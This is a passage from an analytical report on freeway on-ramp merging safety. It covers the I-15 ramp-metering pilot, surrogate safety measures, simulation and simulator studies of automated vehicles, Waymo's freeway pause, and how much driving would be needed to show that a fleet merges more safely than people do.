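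TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026) reports that the trip takes 10 minutes without traffic and 25 to 45 minutes in the afternoon peak. Drivers may have to wait four minutes or more on a ramp. The article says that similar systems cut travel times by 35 to 65 per cent in Australia and around 20 per cent in Denver, but it doesn't give the measurement method. Colorado is also evaluating coordinated metering on 13 miles of Interstate 25, according to CDOT's *Coordinated Adaptive Ramp Meter Pilot*.

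If Interstate 15 matched the Denver figure, the peak trip would be 5 to 9 minutes shorter. A driver who waited four minutes at the first ramp and drove the whole stretch would still save 1 to 5 minutes. Drivers who enter at Winchester Road, the last of the three ramps, use only part of the stretch and could easily lose time.

The project's web page, RCTC's *I-15 Smart Freeway Pilot Project*, lists updates up to early August 2026 but gives no results. RCTC has promised a public dashboard by the end of the year. Once figures appear, comparing them with the baseline will again need care. RCTC collected the baseline data over 90 days starting in February, according to its *Baseline data collection period underway along northbound I-15 in Temecula*, so the first months of the pilot fall in a different season, when schools are closed for part of the time.

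Besides coordinating the signals, RCTC gave one ramp more room for waiting cars and opened the shoulder of another as a lane at certain times. A before-and-after comparison will therefore measure the combined effect of these changes and the speed signs, not the effect of metering alone. Comparing spring 2027 with spring 2026 would at least remove the seasonal difference. The comparison would also need to include the time drivers spend waiting on the ramps.

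## Judging claims about safety

Researchers can measure traffic flow at a merge in an afternoon, but crashes at any one ramp are so rare that researchers usually count close calls instead. Their results depend heavily on how they define a close call.

### Measures used in place of crashes

Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the rear one is catching up. Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. A third measure is the number of times vehicles brake hard, for instance above the 3 m/s² limit in UN Regulation No. 79.

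Suppose M is travelling at 30 m/s when a ramp car merges ahead of it. The first two measures below assume both cars hold their speed, and the last assumes M brakes immediately.

| Ramp car's speed | Distance to M | Time to collision | Post-encroachment time | Braking M needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 5 m | None | 0.17 s | 0 |
| 25 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 0.67 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 0.67 s | 2.5 m/s² |

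Time to collision can understate danger. By this measure the 5 m merge is perfectly safe, but if the ramp car then brakes at 4 m/s² and M brakes equally hard one second later, M hits it at a relative speed of 4 m/s. It can also exaggerate danger, because ramp cars are usually accelerating. At 2 m/s², the ramp car that merged at 25 m/s would reach 30 m/s with M still 14 m behind, even if M never braked.

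Post-encroachment time flags the 5 m merge. It can't distinguish between the other two merges, though one needs four times as much braking as the other.

Hard braking depends on how M's driver responds as much as on the merge. When the ramp car enters at 20 m/s, a driver who brakes at once must decelerate at 2.5 m/s², which is under the threshold. A driver who takes a second to respond must decelerate at 5 m/s², and one who changes lanes instead isn't counted.

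Zhu (2022), in *Coordination and Analysis of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that time to collision suits car following and post-encroachment time suits crossing paths at intersections, but that merging differs from both. Zhu instead measures the headway between the ramp car and M at the merge point, after M has had a chance to brake. Zhu classifies a headway of 1 s or less as a near-crash and one between 1 and 2 s as a conflict.

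By this measure, the ramp car that moves into the middle of the original 55 m gap has a near-crash if M holds its speed, because M passes the same point exactly 1 s later. A 1 s headway is close to ordinary driving, since the average driver in Bham's free-flow data would accept about 1.2 s at this speed. "Near-crash" here means an uncomfortably close merge, not necessarily a narrowly avoided collision.

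### One near-crash between automated vehicles

*Safety analysis of freeway on-ramp merging with the presence of autonomous vehicles* (Zhu and Tasic, 2021) used this headway in about 250,000 simulated merges. The ramp car picks a gap that is at least as large as its acceptable gap and that it can reach in time. It aims for a point half its acceptable gap behind the leader, or as close to that point as it can get. M then brakes if it needs more room, within the limits of its reaction time and brakes. The simulation draws these values at random for every merge. For human drivers, they come from recordings of Interstate 80, where traffic was moving at only about 10 m/s.

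The Federal Highway Administration reports 1,549 near-crashes, of which 1,385 involved two conventional vehicles, 163 involved one conventional and one automated vehicle, and one involved two automated vehicles. These counts mean little without the number of merges for each pairing.

If 5 per cent of vehicles were automated, 90.25 per cent of merges (0.95²) would involve two human drivers, 9.5 per cent (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) a human driver and an automated vehicle, and 0.25 per cent (0.05²) two automated vehicles. If the automated vehicles were also exactly as safe as human drivers, the 1,549 near-crashes would split into about 1,398, 147 and 4, almost the same as the published counts.

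According to Zhu, the simulation ran 50,000 merges at each of five shares of automated vehicles (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent), so it did not test a 5 per cent share. If the vehicles met at random, the number of merges of each kind can be calculated from those shares.

| Vehicles in the merge | Merges | Near-crashes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human-driven | 96,500 | 1,385 | 1.44% |
| One of each | 57,000 | 163 | 0.29% |
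| Two automated | 96,500 | 1 | 0.001% |

The benefit is therefore real within the simulation. Human pairs had 8.5 times as many near-crashes as mixed pairs, but only five times the rate. The estimated rates also fit the ones that Zhu reports for each share, which fall from 1.47 per cent with no automated vehicles to 1.02, 0.52, 0.15 and 0.00 per cent. (Zhu's rates add up to about 1,580 near-crashes, slightly more than the agency's total.)

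The near-zero rate for two automated vehicles is due in large part to the inputs. Even in its most aggressive mode, an automated ramp car accepts no gap under 1.9 s, so it would normally leave about 0.95 s behind it. An automated M targets at least 1.1 s and brakes to reach it, unless its system fails. Since a near-crash means 1 s or less, two working automated vehicles can hardly have one. Conflicts between 1 and 2 s fell much less, from 38.5 per cent of merges with human drivers to 26.3 per cent with full automation.

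Zhu and Tasic also found that the results were sensitive to the gaps that automated vehicles accept and to failures of the driving system. Their simulation included no special cooperation between vehicles, so it is evidence for careful automated driving but doesn't test whether negotiating a gap makes merging safer.

### The platoon experiment

The Federal Highway Administration tested automation and alerts on people in a driving simulator and published the results in December 2025. The 96 drivers, from the Washington, DC area, sat in a full car body on a moving base, facing a screen that covered 220 degrees. Half drove manually, and the other half had Level 3 automation, which does all the driving under set conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. Half of each group received alerts.

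Each driver merged four times, near platoons of one, three, five and seven automated vehicles, for a total of 384 merges. The platoon vehicles kept a time gap of 0.7 s and never made room for the merging car. At the speed limit of 55 mph (25 m/s), that leaves about 17 m between vehicles. A 5 m car in the middle of that space would have 6 m in front and 6 m behind, a time gap of a quarter of a second at each end.

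The alert appeared on the dashboard about 100 m before the driver could see the platoon. It gave the number of vehicles and advised the driver to slow down and merge behind them.

All 52 collisions happened near platoons of three or more vehicles, where 18 per cent of merges involved a collision. The study reports the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of merges with a collision divided by the number without one.

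| Factor | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 automation | 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Alert | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| Seven-vehicle platoon | 2.54 | 1.24 to 5.24 |

If the effects of automation and alerts multiply, these ratios and the total of 52 collisions imply the following rough collision rates near platoons of three or more vehicles: 40 per cent for manual drivers without alerts, 16 per cent for manual drivers with alerts, 12 per cent for automation alone and 4 per cent for both together. Drivers on real roads crash in far fewer than 40 per cent of merges. Even in the experiment described earlier, where pairs of drivers started on a collision course, only 2.8 per cent of merges ended in a crash. The platoon experiment is therefore better evidence of which conditions are safer than of how much safer they are.

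Another problem with comparing manual and automated driving is that the researchers told every driver to hurry. Drivers had to imagine an important doctor's appointment in 20 minutes, with a late fee and no chance of another appointment soon, though they still had to obey the speed limit. This gave manual drivers, but not the automation, a reason to push into a 17 m gap. Drivers merged between platoon vehicles in 32 per cent of the merges where this was possible.

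The Level 3 car's behaviour was also scripted. Without an alert, it reached 55 mph where the ramp lane came alongside the highway, then slowed until it could merge near the end of the lane. With an alert, it adjusted its speed earlier so that the platoon would pass first. A car programmed to wait for the platoon will rarely hit it, so the odds ratio of 0.21 shows the benefit of waiting, which a patient human driver could also get. It is weak evidence of how well a commercial system would detect vehicles or judge gaps.

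Drivers took over in 65 of the 192 automated merges, about a third. Alerts, platoon size, age and sex did not significantly predict who took over. Some drivers said they had expected the car to merge sooner. The agency doesn't report how many of the collisions in Level 3 cars followed a takeover. That number would help separate the script's performance from the driver's.

The evidence for alerts is stronger, because the manual drivers who received them chose their own response. Alerts made drivers much less likely to merge into the middle of a platoon but more likely to merge ahead of it, against the advice on the dashboard. The odds ratio for merging ahead instead of behind was 14.9, with a very wide confidence interval of 2.2 to 102. Some drivers apparently used the early warning to race the platoon to the merge, and the appointment story may have encouraged them.

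Safer merges took longer. Automation added 3.5 s to the average merge and alerts added 1.9 s. Merging near seven vehicles took 5.3 s longer than merging near one, almost exactly the 5.4 s that six more vehicles need to pass at 0.9 s each. Drivers could have avoided much of that wait if the platoon had opened a gap, and the agency recommends testing this next.

### Following automated trucks near ramps

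The gap available to a car joining from a ramp depends on how closely mainline drivers follow one another. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 drivers in virtual-reality headsets drive along a simulated motorway, past three stretches where traffic joined and left. Automated trucks made up 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the vehicles around them.

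As the share of trucks rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the share of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 s fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. Drivers kept the same distance from a given type of vehicle throughout, but they spent more of their following time behind trucks, 8 per cent at the lowest share and 48 per cent at the highest. The fall in short gaps is therefore not evidence that drivers become more careful around automation.

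The two totals are enough for a rough estimate of how drivers followed each type. If *c* is the percentage of time at short gaps behind cars and *t* the percentage behind trucks, then

0.92c + 0.08t = 28.5 and 0.52c + 0.48t = 18.1.

This gives about 31 per cent behind cars and 5 per cent behind trucks. More trucks could therefore leave more room for ramp vehicles even if no driver changed their habits, although trucks also take up more road.

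The effect may not carry over to real roads. Chen and colleagues cite road recordings in which drivers followed trucks more closely than cars, and earlier simulator studies in which drivers shortened their own gaps next to tightly spaced platoons. Their participants were 18 to 45 years old and came from a university mailing list. People also tend to underestimate distances in a headset by about a quarter, so the absolute gaps may be wrong even if the difference between cars and trucks is right.

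The experiment also compared three layouts of a lane reserved for automated vehicles and a road without one. Following gaps and rear-end conflicts showed no detectable difference among the four. Differences between individual drivers accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the variation in the main results, so a simulation that gives every human driver the same parameters omits much of what determines gap size.

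### Lane changes recorded in city traffic

Recordings from real roads avoid the problems of simulators. For *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from data that Waymo's robotaxis collected in several US cities. They sorted the vehicles changing lanes into two groups using ten features, such as the duration of the change and the angle at which the vehicle crossed the line, and sorted the vehicles behind using four. They labelled the gentler group "cooperative" and the other "defective".

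A higher proportion of automated vehicles than of human-driven ones was classed as cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them. But this label describes driving style rather than crash risk. For example, a slow lane change counts towards being cooperative, but a car that merges slowly from a ramp could run out of lane.

The lane changes also took place at average speeds below 25 m/s, a limit Chung and colleagues chose as reasonable for urban roads. They present the work mainly as a method and warn of inaccuracies in the data. One result raises a question for merging models, because the payoff table used earlier for merging is a version of the game of chicken, and that game was rare among the few lane changes in which one side could gain at the other's expense. Most city lane changes are optional, and a driver who finds no gap can stay in the lane.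 The end of an acceleration lane may create a conflict that ordinary lane changes don't.

### What public roads have shown so far

Driverless trucks now share Texas highways with ordinary traffic. The Wall Street Journal article *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes one that let in several cars from an on-ramp in bumper-to-bumper traffic on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. The truck was in M's position and made room as a courtesy. The example is encouraging, but it is a single event in slow traffic and doesn't show how the trucks themselves merge.

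Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, started a second route between Fort Worth and El Paso in October 2025 and has since added routes to Phoenix and Laredo, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*. Its competitor Kodiak still had a safety observer on board in September 2026. Kodiak said its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and it planned to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). A run without a takeover presumably includes at least one successful merge, but neither report gives the number of merges, near misses or crashes at ramps.

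Long-distance trucks will also provide more evidence about yielding than about merging. On a 240-mile trip, a truck may join the highway only once or twice but pass dozens of on-ramps.

Robotaxis join highways more often per mile driven. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred its driverless cars from all freeways in the state, effective 11 November 2026.

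The order was about construction zones, not merging. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said that incident involved no injuries or collisions. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

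The order is therefore not evidence that Waymo's cars merge badly. But the collection of evidence has stopped, because Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Before the pause, it allowed freeway driving in five areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. But the crash reports date from 2021 to 2024, before public freeway service began, so they provide very little evidence about safety on on-ramps.

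Crash rates based on small samples can mislead. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS warned that the Austin sample was too small to be reliable. Counting only merge crashes would make the sample far smaller.

### How much driving it would take

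A rough estimate starts from the earlier US figure of 240,000 to 610,000 police-reported lane-change and merge crashes a year. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year at the time. The estimate also assumes, because no good figures are available, that one in ten of these crashes happens at an on-ramp and that a car joins a highway once every 20 miles on average.

There would then be 24,000 to 61,000 on-ramp crashes a year in 150 billion merges, or one per 2.5 to 6.3 million merges. That would be one on-ramp crash per 49 to 125 million miles of ordinary driving.

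Suppose an automated fleet has no merge crashes, and human drivers would have had *n* crashes on average over the same number of merges. If the fleet's true crash rate were the same as theirs, the chance of seeing no crashes would be e⁻ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent at *n* = 3, so to show at the 5 per cent level that its rate is lower, the fleet needs to complete enough merges that human drivers would have had three crashes on average.

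A fleet that is safer than human drivers but not perfect needs much more driving to show a difference than a perfect one does. If its true crash rate is half the human rate, it has a four-in-five chance of showing a difference at the same 5 per cent level after enough driving for humans to be expected to crash about 20 times. The table applies this test to other improvements and assumes the human rate is known exactly.

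| Fleet's true merge-crash rate | Expected human crashes needed | Merges | Miles of ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, with no crashes observed | 3 | 7 to 19 million | 150 to 375 million |
| 68% lower | 9 | 22 to 56 million | 0.4 to 1.1 billion |
| 50% lower | 20 | 49 to 125 million | 1.0 to 2.5 billion |
| 20% lower | 140 | 340 to 880 million | 7 to 18 billion |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That would be enough for the first row only at the favourable end of the range and if the cars had used highways as often as ordinary drivers do. Most of their driving has probably been on city streets.

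Walford cites a figure of more than half a million Waymo trips a week. If one trip in ten included a highway merge, the fleet would make about 2.6 million merges a year. Showing that its crash rate was half the human rate would take about 50 to 125 million merges, or 19 to 48 years, during which the software would change many times. Trucks that merge twice in a 240-mile trip would need to drive 6 to 15 billion miles to make that many merges.

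The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Even so, crash data alone are unlikely to prove soon that any driverless fleet merges more safely than people do. Pooling data from several companies would help, but Walford (2026) explains in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* that they don't have to report their mileage. Researchers would also need to count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. About half of all human crashes go unreported, so comparing every crash in a company's log with police records would make an equally safe fleet look about twice as dangerous.

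Near-crashes accumulate much faster than crashes. At the 1.47 per cent near-crash rate in Zhu's simulation, human drivers would have 20 near-crashes in about 1,400 merges. But at the crash rates assumed above, there would be 36,000 to 92,000 near-crashes for every crash. A fleet could halve its near-crashes and still crash more often if a few of its merges failed in unusual ways, for example because a sensor missed a motorcycle. Formal guarantees don't cover that kind of sensor failure either.

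Another approach is to compare the software with a model of a careful, competent driver in the same situation. Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles*, apply this to highway merging, building on the driver models in UN Regulation No. 157. Even one crash is informative if the model driver would have avoided it. However, the test is only as good as the model, and it covers only the situations its designers included.
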